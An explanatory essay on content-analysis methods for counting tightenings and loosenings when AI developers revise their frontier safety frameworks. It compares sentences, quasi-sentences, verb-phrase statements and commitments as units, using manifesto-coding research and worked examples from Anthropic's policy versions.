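# Choosing the unit of analysis when coding revisions of AI safety policies

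## What is counted when a safety framework is revised

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out how it will assess and manage severe risks from its most capable models, such as the risk that a model helps someone build a biological weapon. Developers revise these policies, and researchers compare the versions to see whether the promises have become stricter or less strict. Some researchers count how many changes tightened the framework and how many loosened it, which requires them to first decide what one change is.

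Suppose a framework contains this invented passage: "Before each release, an outside team will test the model. The tests will cover biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and sabotage by the model itself. An outside team is one with no financial stake in the company." The next version omits the passage. A researcher who counts duties records one loosening, because the developer has dropped one duty, outside testing. A researcher who counts sentences records three, and one who counts each listed item as a separate promise records four. Suppose the same revision also tightens two other duties, each stated in a single sentence. Loosenings then make up a third of the changes on the first count, three fifths on the second and two thirds on the third. All three researchers agree about what changed in the text, but the first will report that the framework mostly tightened and the other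 two that it mostly loosened.

### The frameworks and their versions

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed policies of this kind in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. Sixteen companies agreed to publish their own at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. By the time of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve had done so: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Most of the frameworks are conditional. The developer names a capability threshold (a level of ability at which a model could enable severe harm), commits to testing its models against it, and states which safeguards it will apply if a model reaches it. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. All twelve included some provision for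 updating the policy.

Developers have used that provision very unevenly. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of unannounced changes, found at least two labeled versions for only seven of the twelve developers: the six in the table below and Naver, which has two.

| Developer | Framework | Versions | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 9 | September 2023 (1.0); October 2024 (2.0); March 2025 (2.1); May 2025 (2.2); February 2026 (3.0); April 2026 (3.1 and 3.2); May 2026 (3.3); July 2026 (3.4) |
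| xAI | Risk Management Framework | 5 | 10 February 2025 (draft); 20 February 2025; August 2025; December 2025; June 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 4 | May 2024 (1.0); February 2025 (2.0); September 2025 (3.0); April 2026 (3.1) |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 2 | December 2023 (beta); April 2025 (2) |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | 2 | Version 1.1; version 2 (2026) |
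| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | 2 | Version 1; 2026 version |

The counts for Meta, Microsoft and xAI are Zhu's, as of September 2026. The dates for Anthropic come from the changelog at the end of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and Google DeepMind keeps its own dated list. Version 3.4 still appears to be Anthropic's current text. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the latest dated entry on the company's policy page in November was a risk report from August. OpenAI's framework is the most likely to change soon. Constantin (2026) reported the rewrite on August 18 in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Two weeks later, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company was still applying the April 2025 version to its newest model.

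Even counting versions involves a decision. Zhu counts five for xAI, including a draft that the company replaced after ten days. Zhu also found nine files that developers had replaced with changed text at the same address or under the same version label, without assigning a new number. Two of those replacements changed what the developer had promised, and a researcher who relies on version numbers will miss both.

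### Why the count matters

Counts of tightenings and loosenings support public claims that safety frameworks are eroding or improving. They also matter legally, because California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, imposes duties when a framework undergoes a "material modification" but doesn't define that term.

Both developers and outsiders make public claims about revisions. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described version 2 as bringing "stronger requirements" for reducing risk. The newsletter article *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judged that revision an improvement overall but called its new governance section thin. In GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, researchers at the AI governance institute welcomed the new reports Anthropic had promised but worried that other developers would use the revision as an excuse to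 weaken their own commitments. Each of these claims judges a whole document, which gives a reader who disagrees few specifics to dispute. A count is easier to check, provided the reader knows what was counted.

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework and comply with it, so a revision can change what the law requires of the company. After a material modification, the developer has thirty days to publish the new text with a justification. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice similarly asks signatories to keep a changelog stating how and why the framework changed, and to send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. Zhu points out that "material modification" in SB 53 applies to the framework as a whole, whereas researchers usually judge individual commitments. Their judgments therefore have to be converted into a judgment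 about the whole framework. A count of one, three or four can't settle whether losing the invented passage above would be a material modification of a forty-page policy, though a larger number will probably look more material.

The best-known frameworks may not be the documents that carry the legal duties. Anthropic notes in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it deals with SB 53's requirements in separate compliance documents. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May for the same purpose (unrelated to Microsoft's framework of the same name), while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

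### From text to tally

These counts come from content analysis, the coding of texts under written rules that another person could apply. Content analysis of revisions has five steps.

The researcher first chooses which documents to compare. For a single revision, these are a version pair, two consecutive versions of one framework, but developers also move promises between documents. Anthropic now keeps its concrete safety goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap outside the policy and logs changes to them separately. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed a goal on finding weaknesses in its safeguards and removed it from the Roadmap on October 19, 2026. A study of the policy alone will miss that change. It may also record a promise as deleted when the developer has only moved it to another document.

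The next step is unitizing, which means dividing each document into the pieces that will each receive a code. Repetition makes this harder. The current Anthropic policy contains a table whose middle column summarizes the company's planned safeguards, and a footnote explains that the column adds no plans beyond those stated elsewhere. A researcher who counts sentences will therefore count such a plan twice, while one who counts commitments can treat the two statements as one.

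The third step is to match the units of the earlier version with those of the later one. A unit can be reworded, moved to another section, split, merged with a neighbor or deleted. A coder who fails to recognize a relocated promise will wrongly record a loosening where it used to be and an addition where it is now. Some matches are unclear. In version 2.1, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for its next safety level by the time it built models at the current level. It instead adopted a general promise to reconsider all its capability thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. This counts as one changed unit if the second promise is the successor of the first, but as one loosening and one addition if the second promise is new.

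Then the coder decides whether each change tightens or loosens the developer's commitments. Deleting a commitment counts as a loosening. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy loosened a commitment by lengthening one of the intervals that trigger a full assessment of its models from three months to six. Version 3.2 tightened one by giving the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, the power to approve the outside reviewers of its risk reports. An addition is a commitment in the later version that has no counterpart in the earlier one, such as the requirement in version 3.4 that Anthropic disclose publicly, at a high level, when it has redacted a risk report. Anthropic remarked that its previous report already met that requirement, but this does not affect the code, which records what the developer has promised and not how it behaves. Some changes are mixed. For example, a developer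 might test twice as often but exempt its smaller models.

All of these codes apply only to material changes, those that alter what a commitment requires. Without that filter, a count can include edits that leave every commitment unchanged. ConductAtlas (2026), a commercial service that tracks companies' policies, logged an update to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework in August 2026 and counted one modified sentence, but OpenAI had only replaced a featured article on the web page with a newer one. The service rated the change as low in severity but still counted the sentence.

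Last, the researcher adds up the codes. A common summary is the loosening share, the number of loosenings divided by the number of tightenings and loosenings together:

loosening share = loosenings ÷ (tightenings + loosenings)

Additions are left out of this fraction and counted separately, because it is often unclear how binding a new passage is. Anthropic describes its Roadmaps as a new requirement under version 3.0, but in the same paragraph it calls the goals in them public goals rather than hard commitments. Counting every such goal as a tightening would make the policy look much stricter than Anthropic considers it to be.

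### The coded unit and its context

A coder usually has to read more text than the unit that receives the code. In version 2.2, Anthropic (2026) amended one footnote, which is the coded unit here. The old footnote excluded highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders from a security standard called ASL-3, and the new one excludes all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. The surrounding section, which is the unit's context, makes clear that the standard does not require the company to defend against the people listed, so the longer list loosens the standard. A coder who saw only the list might take the change for wider protection.

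The context a coder reads around a unit does not add to the count, but it can change which code the unit gets. Suppose a developer deletes a sentence promising outside tests, but an equivalent promise remains twelve pages later. A coder who may read only the surrounding paragraph will record a loosening, while one who may read the whole framework will record no material change. Two studies that use the same unit can therefore disagree if their coders were given different amounts of text to read.

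### Five candidate units

Developers don't use a consistent unit to count their own revisions either. For version 3.1, Anthropic reported two minor updates on its policy page, plus small edits for style and clarity. In the changelog inside the policy, it listed three points, adding one about how the company uses internal feedback on its risk reports. It counted five changes for version 3.4. For version 3.0, a complete rewrite, it gave no number in the changelog and referred readers to a separate post.

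Researchers have five main candidates:

- A sentence is whatever stands between one full stop and the next, with list items sometimes counted separately.
- A clause is a part of a sentence that makes a single statement, so that a long sentence can yield several units.
- A commitment is a statement in which the developer binds itself to a practice, whether firmly ("we will") or loosely ("we aim to").
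- An obligation is a single rule specifying who must, may or must not do what, and under which conditions.
- A section, topic or checklist criterion is everything the framework contains on one subject, such as outside testing, judged as a whole.

Sentences are the easiest unit to find, but commitments and obligations are closer to what a reader of a safety framework wants to know about. Sections and topics are few enough for one person to judge carefully, but a single code then has to cover many separate changes, some of which may point in opposite directions.

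Researchers usually choose among these units before seeing any results. This is good practice because it stops them from picking the unit that gives the answer they hoped for, but it also makes the choice easy to overlook. Klaus Krippendorff, whose textbook on content analysis Zhu follows, regards unitizing as the decision that most shapes such a study and is least visible in its results. Few studies report it as a source of uncertainty. Zhu does, by recalculating the study's main rate with whole sections as the unit. An ordinary confidence interval can't replace that check because it depends on the number of units. Splitting every unit into three equal parts makes the interval about 40 percent narrower without adding any information about the framework.

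## Sentences as the unit

A fixed punctuation rule is enough to divide a framework into sentences. Two researchers working independently can apply the rule to the same document and get the same list of units, and so can a program. Clauses, commitments and obligations are harder to identify because someone has to interpret the text before counting them.

A mechanical rule for dividing the text into sentences matters most when the researcher already expects a particular answer. Someone who believes that frameworks are eroding may, in good faith, count three promises in a deleted passage and only one in a new passage of the same length. The rule prevents this because nobody judges content until the list of units is complete. Coders will still disagree about whether a given sentence became stricter, but they will be judging the same sentence, and a critic can cite it by number.

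Sentences are also easy to find. Existing language software can locate them, but not the boundaries between statements. According to *Strategies for political-statement segmentation* (2025), this limits the practical use of models that are otherwise good at labeling political statements, since someone must first mark where each statement begins and ends. Units that software can find also make it easier to reanalyze old documents with new questions. *A natural sentences approach to the computer coding of party manifestos* (2003) described a computer-aided technique for coding new manifestos faster and for recoding old ones under new categories. A researcher who wanted to follow a new risk through all nine versions of Anthropic's policy could likewise reuse the existing list of sentences and change only the codes.

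### The test on party manifestos

The best evidence for using sentences as the unit comes from political science. The Manifesto Project measures the share of a party's election manifesto devoted to each of 56 categories, such as support for environmental protection. Its coders divide each manifesto into quasi-sentences (sentences, or parts of sentences, that make a single statement) and assign each one to a category. A category's share is the percentage of quasi-sentences assigned to it.

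Däubler, Benoit and colleagues (2012), in *Natural Sentences as Valid Units for Coded Political Texts*, asked whether splitting sentences into quasi-sentences is worth the trouble. They object that each coder has to decide where one statement ends and the next begins, which makes the units unreliable. Defenders of quasi-sentences accept this unreliability for the sake of validity, because a sentence may contain two statements and a single code will lose one of them. But coders don't always split such sentences. One sentence in the Australian National Party's 2001 manifesto affirmed the need for both production and environmental sustainability. The coder treated it as a single unit about the environment, although the first half could plausibly have been a separate unit about productivity.

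To find out whether quasi-sentences add information in practice, the team recorded 8,481 of them from manifestos that the Project's coders had already marked up by hand. The team's working rules, published separately as *Coding Instructions and Dataset Description from Manifesto Text Unitization Study* (Benoit, Daubler and colleagues 2011), required a row for each quasi-sentence with its original category, its length in words and the number identifying the natural sentence that contained it. A natural sentence is marked off by punctuation or list formatting alone. Because both units carried the same original codes, the team could compare the category shares that each unit produced without having anyone recode the text.

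They found no measurable loss of validity from using natural sentences, and concluded that the usual justification for quasi-sentences is unfounded.

Some arithmetic makes this result less surprising. In an excerpt from the British Liberal Democrats' 1999 European manifesto, there were 83 natural sentences and 112 quasi-sentences, or about 1.35 quasi-sentences per sentence. If all parts of a sentence belong to the same category, the two shares are related as follows:

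share of quasi-sentences = share of sentences × (quasi-sentences per sentence in the category ÷ quasi-sentences per sentence overall)

Suppose a category accounts for 20 percent of the sentences, and its sentences average 1.5 quasi-sentences each, compared with 1.35 across all sentences. Its share of quasi-sentences is then 20 × 1.5 ÷ 1.35, or about 22 percent. A category whose sentences are of average complexity has the same share under either unit. Giving a single code to a sentence that mixes two categories loses information, but across a long manifesto the losses in one category can partly offset the losses in another.

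### How mechanical the rule is

Däubler and colleagues ended a natural sentence at a full stop, question mark, exclamation mark or semicolon, but not at a colon. They counted each bullet point as a sentence, even if it was a fragment, and did not count the short introduction to a list separately. In an example from their instructions, "Our party will do" followed by three bullet points counts as three sentences.

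A few cases still needed judgment. Some manifestos separated list items only with line breaks, and the instructions told coders to divide these lists if the items were obviously separate statements. Where a Project coder had marked several sentences as one quasi-sentence, they counted as a single natural sentence, so the supposedly mechanical unit depended on the earlier coder's judgment. The team also left the automatic handling of bullet points for later. Their description of sentence division as "perfectly reliable" is therefore slightly too strong for this procedure, though a stricter rule could remove these exceptions.

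Safety frameworks pose a few more problems for a program. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) contains many full stops that don't end a sentence, as in "e.g." and "Section 3.6". It also has one more footnote than version 3.0, so the later footnotes all have new numbers. A program that compares the plain text of the two versions will flag at least three sentences in which only the footnote number changed. Programmers can fix these problems once and publish the fix.

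A harder problem is that punctuation has little to do with how much a developer promises. The same policy lists six duties of the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of implementing it, and separates them with semicolons, so they count as six sentences under the rule. If Anthropic replaced the semicolons with commas, they would count as one sentence, but the officer's duties wouldn't change. Everyone who applied the rule would agree on the count for each version, so perfect agreement is no evidence that the sentence is a sensible unit.

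### Coding by the crowd

People with no special training can also code units that need no interpretation. *Crowd-sourced Text Analysis* (Benoit, Conway and colleagues, 2016) replaced expert coders with many paid online workers. *Crowd-coding of political manifestos*, in the textbook *Bit by Bit*, describes the method. The researchers split 18 British manifestos, from three parties and six elections between 1987 and 2010, into sentences. Workers judged whether each sentence concerned economic policy, social policy or neither, and which way it leaned. About five people coded each sentence, and a statistical model combined their answers, allowing for differences between workers and in sentence difficulty. In all, about 1,500 people supplied 200,000 ratings.

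Individual workers' ratings varied more than those of the ten or so political scientists who rated the same manifestos, but the two groups' combined estimates agreed closely. The team then turned to immigration, for which the Manifesto Project had no category because the topic was not prominent when its scheme was designed in the 1980s. Workers coded eight parties' manifestos from the 2010 election in five hours, giving more than 22,000 responses for $360, or less than two cents each. The team repeated the exercise two months later and got closely matching results.

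A similar system could work for safety frameworks, though workers would probably need more help than they do with manifestos. Workers can usually tell from a sentence alone whether it is about immigration, but anyone comparing two versions of a framework also has to read the surrounding text.

### From category shares to changes

Both manifesto studies measured what a whole document emphasizes or what position it takes, and neither counted changes. Däubler and colleagues explicitly assume that the purpose of coding is to produce an aggregate measure and that differences between individual units are not of interest in themselves. A researcher who asks how much of a framework concerns security, and whether that share has grown since the last version, also needs an aggregate measure and can rely on their result.

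A count of tightenings and loosenings depends entirely on differences between individual units. When Anthropic lengthened a testing interval from three months to six, the commitment became looser, but the sentence was still about testing. This change left the category shares the same, whether the researcher counts sentences or quasi-sentences. Two choices of unit can therefore produce the same category shares but different counts of changes.

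Errors also matter more in small counts. Benoit, Laver and Mikhaylov (2009), in *Treating Words as Data with Error*, estimated the uncertainty of the Manifesto Project's figures by repeatedly resampling the coded quasi-sentences, which works because each unit contributes a little to a large total. Two miscoded units among 8,481 would hardly affect a category's share, but in a revision with five material changes, two miscoded changes are 40 percent of the total.

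### Counting edits to AI policies

Existing text-level counts of revisions to AI policies include a lot of irrelevant material. In July 2026 the tracking service ConductAtlas (2026) compared two copies of the web page on which OpenAI announced its Frontier Governance Framework, and reported two of the page's eight sentences as modified. One had lost a title line, and the other had gained the label "Loading…" next to a button for sharing the page. Neither edit changed OpenAI's commitments, which are set out in a separate document linked from the page. The second "sentence" was also an artifact that combined the text of a link and a button with the first words of the announcement. ConductAtlas rated the edits low in severity, but anyone adding up modified sentences across many entries would still count them.

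A redline, a marked-up copy that shows every textual difference between two versions, leaves out web-page clutter but still marks immaterial edits. Zhu traced Anthropic's revision from version 3.0 to 3.1 in full and found 15 marked edits in the redline. Six were editorial: the version number, the date, two inserted words, the new changelog entry and a sentence that only gave a permission. The other nine produced five material changes. Of the 61 commitments Zhu traced, 56 stayed the same, four became looser and one was new.

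Counting sentences gives a third result. Under the delimiter rule of Däubler and colleagues, 24 sentences differ between Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) and version 3.1, leaving aside the cover and the table of contents:

| Passage | Sentences that differ | What the edit did |
|---|---|---|
| Changelog entry | 7 added | Described the revision |
| Threshold for automated AI research | 1 modified, 5 added | Redefined when a model crosses the threshold |
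| Definition of a "highly capable" model | 1 modified, 3 removed | Replaced a full definition with a reference to the threshold |
| Internal feedback on risk reports | 1 modified, 1 added | Dropped the requirement for separate reviewers; allowed the company to use the feedback to improve the report |
| Internal models that a risk report must cover | 1 modified | Compared their risks with those of models in earlier reports, instead of with those of public models |
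| Commitments related to competitors | 2 added | Noted that the company may also pause development in other circumstances |
| Missing words | 2 modified | Supplied one word in each of two sentences |

The changelog entry contains no commitments and is a single edit in the redline, but it accounts for seven of the 24 sentences, more than any other passage. The threshold accounts for six more, partly because Anthropic added a three-sentence footnote explaining what "double the rate of progress" means. Anthropic said readers had pointed out that the old wording could refer either to progress in AI capabilities or to the productivity of researchers. A developer that explains a change at length will generate more changed sentences than one that makes the same change briefly.

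The sentence counts also mislead about the direction of the change. Zhu's coding of version 3.1 shows four loosenings and no tightenings. But the revision added fifteen sentences and removed only three, so someone who took added text as a sign of a stricter policy would think it had mostly expanded Anthropic's commitments. Labeling sentences as modified, added or removed does not reveal the loosenings, because the labels describe changes to the text rather than to the company's obligations.

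Zhu considered counting every textual edit and rejected the idea because editorial changes would inflate the total.

### Sentences as a first pass

Defenders of the sentence can reasonably reply that it should be used to find changes, not to count them. A program compares the two versions and lists every sentence that differs. Coders then read the list, discard the editorial differences and judge what remains. The program's comparison needs no interpretation, so anyone can repeat it and check that no edited passage is missing. For version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy, it would reduce 19 pages to 24 sentences, and a coder could quickly set aside at least nine of them (the changelog entry and the two missing words).

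Zhu's procedure gave sentences a similar role. A language model did the first round of coding using both versions of the policy, a list of candidate sentences, and the developer's account of the revision. The candidate sentences were only an input, and the codes applied to commitments. This keeps much of the advantage of a mechanical unit, because a second researcher can start from the same candidates, but the tally doesn't depend on punctuation.

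A comparison of sentences can still miss a change when a commitment depends on a term that the developer defines elsewhere. Version 3.0 called a model "highly capable" if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In version 3.1, a model qualifies if it could fully replace Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons plausibly related to automated research. Three of Anthropic's commitments depend on this term. The company promises an outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a highly capable model. It also promises to delay development in certain circumstances if it is well ahead of its competitors in building such a model, or if their safety measures are stronger than its own. All three commitments have the same wording in both versions, so none appears among the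 24 sentences, even though the condition that activates them has changed.

The remedy is to add every sentence that uses a redefined term to the candidates. A program can find most of these sentences by searching for the term, but a coder first has to notice that the definition has changed in substance. The coder also has to decide whether a new definition counts as one change or as a change to each of the three commitments, which can't be determined from the list of sentences.

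The first pass saves less work when a developer rewrites the whole document. Anthropic did this for version 3.0, in which Zhu found 86 material changes. Few sentences in such a revision have an obvious counterpart in the earlier text, so the list of differences is nearly as long as the two documents combined. Coders then have to match the versions by meaning from the start.

Even in a small revision, coders must still decide how to count each sentence that remains after the first pass. In an earlier version of Anthropic's rule on internal feedback, a single sentence provided for separate reviewers to comment on each risk report and look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. A coder could treat that sentence as one promise about feedback or as several, and a later version might tighten one part while loosening another.

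## Clauses as the unit

Researchers who use clauses as the unit would divide the sentence about internal feedback so that each statement gets its own code. They need a rule for where one statement ends and the next begins. Political scientists have worked on such rules for decades, mostly in the Manifesto Project.

### Why the Manifesto Project divides sentences

The project started in 1979 as the Manifesto Research Group, whose members wanted to compare party policies in different countries. They extended a set of categories that David Robertson had created for British parties. At first each member coded the manifestos of one country, and the group settled hard cases by discussion. From 1989 the WZB, a social science institute in Berlin, paid for coders, who had not taken part in those discussions and needed written instructions. According to *The Manifesto Corpus* (Merz, Regel and Lewandowski,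 2016), the collection goes back to 1945. *Strategies for political-statement segmentation and labelling in unstructured text* (Nikolaev and Papay, 2025) puts its coverage at more than 60 countries and almost 40 languages.

Counting whole sentences could distort the category shares. In *Manifesto Coding Instructions*, Volkens (2002) gives the example of a party that writes two sentences, "We will cut taxes" and "We will reduce our military forces." Another party might write "We will cut taxes and reduce our military forces." Volkens regards the difference as a question of style. If coders counted sentences, they would record only one statement for the second party and have to file it under either taxes or the military. Cova (2023), in *Back to the basics*, adds that sentence length varies with the party family, the language and the country. Comparing sentence counts would therefore partly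 measure differences in writing style.

The same thing can happen between two versions of a safety framework. If a new editor joins two short promises with "and", deleting both later might count as one loosening instead of two.

### The quasi-sentence rule

Volkens defines a quasi-sentence as a set of words that contains exactly one political idea. It ends where the idea ends and never extends past the full stop. To find the boundaries, coders try to split a sentence into several complete ones by repeating its nouns or verbs. The combined sentence about taxes and the military can be split this way, so it becomes two units.

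In one of the handbook's examples, a party announces new initiatives in international policy and then makes six promises: to promote peace, ban chemical weapons, refuse to deploy Cruise missiles, start talks on removing nuclear bases, give more aid to developing countries and protect refugees. Volkens counts seven quasi-sentences, the announcement and the six promises. Three of the promises concern disarmament and belong to the same category, but they count separately because each names a distinct policy. Volkens prints the promises once as a bulleted list and once as a running sentence with commas, and counts seven quasi-sentences both times. Under the punctuation rule of Däubler and colleagues, the bulleted version would contain seven natural sentences and the running version only two. Quasi-sentences therefore avoid the semicolon problem that arises with the six duties of Anthropic's Responsible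 Scaling Officer.

Another example is "Because we want freedom, we need strong military forces." This is a conclusion with a reason attached, but Volkens counts two quasi-sentences because the party names two goals, freedom and military strength. The reason gets as much weight as the conclusion. That makes sense for a measure of emphasis, since a party that keeps invoking freedom is emphasizing it.

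Later editions keep the definition but state the tests differently. According to Merz and colleagues' summary of the 2011 edition, a quasi-sentence contains exactly one statement or message and never extends beyond one sentence. Coders split a sentence if it contains unrelated statements, which semicolons may indicate, or if different parts could receive different codes. Cova reports that the fifth edition, from 2021, again defines the unit as one statement or "message".

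The test about different codes makes the number of units depend on the list of categories. The three disarmament promises are related and share a category, so a coder who applied the 2011 tests strictly could leave them together. The problem is worse for a researcher who uses this test to count changes. Suppose one sentence loosens three duties, and another loosens one and tightens one. If every duty is a unit, there are four loosenings and one tightening, so 80 percent of the changes are loosenings. If the coder splits a sentence only where the codes differ, the first sentence counts as one loosening and the second as one of each, which lowers the share to 67 percent. The second method gives more weight to a sentence that changes duties in both directions than to one that changes them all in the same direction.

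Even trained coders sometimes leave a sentence whole when the rule seems to require a split. The coder marked the Australian National Party's sentence about sustainability as one unit, for example. Both versions of the rule seem to support the split that Däubler and colleagues find plausible, because the party names two issues and each has its own category. But the coder's reading is also defensible. The party calls environmental sustainability the "matching twin" of production sustainability, and its one idea may be that they belong together. Readers can reasonably disagree about what the "one idea" in a sentence is, so that criterion does not settle whether to split it.

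Researchers often can't check how coders resolved such cases in older manifestos. Until 2009 the project mostly published only the totals for each category. Benoit and colleagues found that some of the hand-coded manifestos had no marks between the units. Since 2009 coders have worked on digital texts, and the project stores each code with the words it applies to. A study of safety frameworks should do the same, so that critics can dispute where a unit begins or ends as well as how it was coded.

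Nikolaev and Papay measured how much uncertain boundaries affect automated coding. They trained a language model to divide manifestos from 41 countries into statements and label each one. Its F1 score, which penalizes both missed and wrongly marked statements, was 41 out of 100 when both the boundaries and the label had to be exactly right, and 49 when the model was given the human coders' boundaries. Yet its estimates of the manifestos' left–right positions were about equally good in both cases, correlating at 0.74 and 0.75 with the positions derived from human coding. Boundary errors, like miscoded units, matter much less in a summary measure of this kind than in a list of changes. The model was small by current standards, and a newer one would probably score higher.

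### Splitting by grammar

The Austrian National Election Study divides text by grammar rather than by ideas. Dolezal, Ennser-Jedenastik and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Manifestos in their Electoral Context*, describe its statements as "semantically complete units based on syntax". They start from Noam Chomsky's notion of a kernel sentence, the shortest string of words that forms a complete sentence, such as "we will cut taxes". The general rule is one statement per verb phrase. A verb phrase here is a verb with a single object, so if a verb has several objects, the coder records a separate statement for each, repeating the verb.

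In 2006 the Austrian People's Party committed itself, in one sentence, to securing a successful economy, a reliable welfare system, opportunities in learning and education, healthy food and a healthy environment. Dolezal and colleagues derive six statements from this sentence because they count "opportunities in learning" and "opportunities in education" separately. Coders then reduce each statement to a standard form, such as the party's name followed by "for healthy food products".

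A coder who follows this rule doesn't have to decide whether learning and education are one political idea. The Australian sentence would become two statements, because the party affirms the need for two things, joined by "and". Two people who parse a sentence the same way will get the same units, even if they plan to use different categories. The Austrian coders could therefore finish dividing a manifesto before coding it.

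The rule still leaves some decisions to the coder. In the People's Party's sentence, "for the future" contains a noun, but Dolezal and colleagues treat it as a detail of the plan and not as another object. Telling details from objects takes grammatical skill. The team tested applicants' grammar, and in one early round it screened more than 130 people to hire seven. It reports high agreement between coders (an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement). But that figure measures agreement on whether a statement is left-wing, right-wing or neither. It doesn't measure whether two coders would divide a manifesto in the same places.

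Coders also have to split phrases that few readers would see as two statements. They gave the two statements about learning and education the same code, for education policy in general. When the Freedom Party mentioned 400,000 people who care for "their relatives or close acquaintances" at home, the coders split this into one statement about relatives and another about acquaintances, and coded both as home care. Volkens is less strict in the Manifesto Project's training material and treats a commitment to "a major new effort in education and training" as a single quasi-sentence.

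In a study of 12,852 sentences from three Austrian elections, Dolezal and colleagues found that 64 percent contained more than one statement, but only 33 percent contained more than one of the study's roughly 650 issue codes. Coders therefore split 31 percent of all sentences into statements about a single issue. Dolezal and colleagues emphasize the 33 percent that covered several issues, and argue that coding whole sentences would lose substantial policy detail. They accept that the loss would matter little for broad summaries, because each issue's share of attention measured by statements correlated above 0.97 with its share measured by sentences. In a count of changes, however, every extra statement can add to the total, even if it concerns the same issue as the statement next to it.

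### Both rules on one commitment

This invented sentence from a safety framework has two main verbs and a list of three items: "We will restrict access to model weights, training code and research notes and report any theft to the government." (Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model.)

| Rule | Units | What each unit contains |
|---|---|---|
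| Natural sentence | 1 | The whole sentence |
| Quasi-sentence | 2 | Restrict access to weights, code and notes; report theft |
| One statement per verb phrase | 4 | Restrict access to weights; restrict access to code; restrict access to notes; report theft |

The count is two quasi-sentences if restricting access is treated as one idea. A coder who saw protecting weights and protecting notes as separate policies could count four, just as Volkens counted three promises about disarmament.

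Suppose the next version drops research notes from the list but requires the company to report a theft within 24 hours. A coder who can give the sentence only one code has to call the change mixed or decide which half matters more. With either clause rule, the coder records a loosening for the dropped item and a tightening for the reporting requirement. The strongest argument for using clauses in a revision study is that coding whole sentences can hide loosenings. Mixed changes usually count as neither tightenings nor loosenings, so a developer could keep a serious loosening out of the loosening share by adding a small improvement to the same sentence.

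The two clause rules give the same result for that revision but not for a bigger one. If the developer deletes the whole promise to restrict access and adds the 24-hour deadline, the quasi-sentence coder still records one loosening and one tightening, a loosening share of 50 percent. A coder using the Austrian rule records three loosenings and one tightening, a share of 75 percent. The Austrian figure depends on how many items the developer had listed, and a shorter phrase such as "sensitive material" might have covered all of them.

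Some mixed changes also occur within a single clause, as when "We will test every model twice a year" becomes "We will test our largest models four times a year." Each version has one verb and one object, so the coder cannot split the change under either rule and still needs a code for mixed changes.

Coding by clause helps when a developer packs too much into one sentence, but not when it spreads one duty over several. A quasi-sentence can't extend past a full stop, so the invented three-sentence promise of outside testing would still make at least three units.

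### Emphasis and commitment

Political scientists have already used quasi-sentences to compare two versions of a document. Merz and colleagues searched the party leaderships' drafts for an approximate match to each quasi-sentence in the final 2013 election programs of the German Social Democrats and Greens. Almost half of the statements in the Greens' final program had been added at the party convention. This shows that clauses can serve as units for comparing versions, but the method covers less than a revision study needs to. Because the search started from the final text, it could not find statements that the delegates had deleted. Approximate matching would also probably treat a promise to test every three months and a promise to test every six months as the same statement.

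The Manifesto Project's rules for dividing sentences suit questions about emphasis, such as how much delegates changed a party's program and on which issues. A researcher who studies a safety framework needs to know what binds the developer, but a party or a company can cover many topics without promising anything. One sentence in a training text that Volkens includes, from the British Liberal/SDP Alliance of 1983, calls unemployment a scandal and lists the damage it does to careers, young people, national resources, industrial recovery and social peace. That sentence counts as seven quasi-sentences in six categories but contains no promise. Volkens also counts linking sentences, so in a passage about farmers, the announcement that several measures will follow is a unit about agriculture, just like the measures themselves.

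Dividing by topic can also leave two duties in one unit. "We will test each model before release and again after every major update" concerns only testing, so a coder who follows the later editions has little reason to split it. If the developer then makes the first test stricter and drops the second, the change to that unit is again mixed, and the coder loses the main advantage of using clauses.

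The project's coding rules also include the instruction, quoted by Cova, that "goals usually take precedence over means". Cova concludes that quasi-sentences may not be the best unit for researchers interested in particular policies. In safety frameworks, the developer has often committed itself to the means. If a company replaces "To prevent theft, we will keep model weights on isolated servers" with "To prevent theft, we will take appropriate measures", its goal stays the same but its commitment is much weaker.

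Researchers can partly solve this by keeping the units and changing the codes. Horn, Kevins and colleagues (2017) did so in *Peeping at the Corpus* for the project's category "Welfare State Expansion", which includes favorable mentions of introducing, maintaining or expanding social services. A party that defends existing pensions therefore gets the same code as one that promises higher pensions. Horn and colleagues recoded the quasi-sentences in 20 German manifestos, separating praise or criticism of the present system from statements about its future. They found that the category did mostly capture demands for expansion, which they could not have learned from the original codes alone.

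The Austrian study includes a similar filter from the start. Its coders mark statements that only report facts, such as the one about 400,000 carers, and Dolezal and colleagues leave these out when they calculate a party's position. Coders of safety frameworks could likewise set aside reasons, descriptions and linking sentences before counting. But a filter can only remove units, so it can't rejoin a promise the coder has already split into three, or separate two duties the coder left together because they shared a topic. To do either, the researcher has to change the rule for dividing the text from "one statement" to "one promise".

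## Discrete commitments as the unit

People who compare two versions of a safety framework usually want to know what the developer promised and whether the promise still stands. Counting commitments is the most direct way to find out, because each unit is one promise, however many words it takes.

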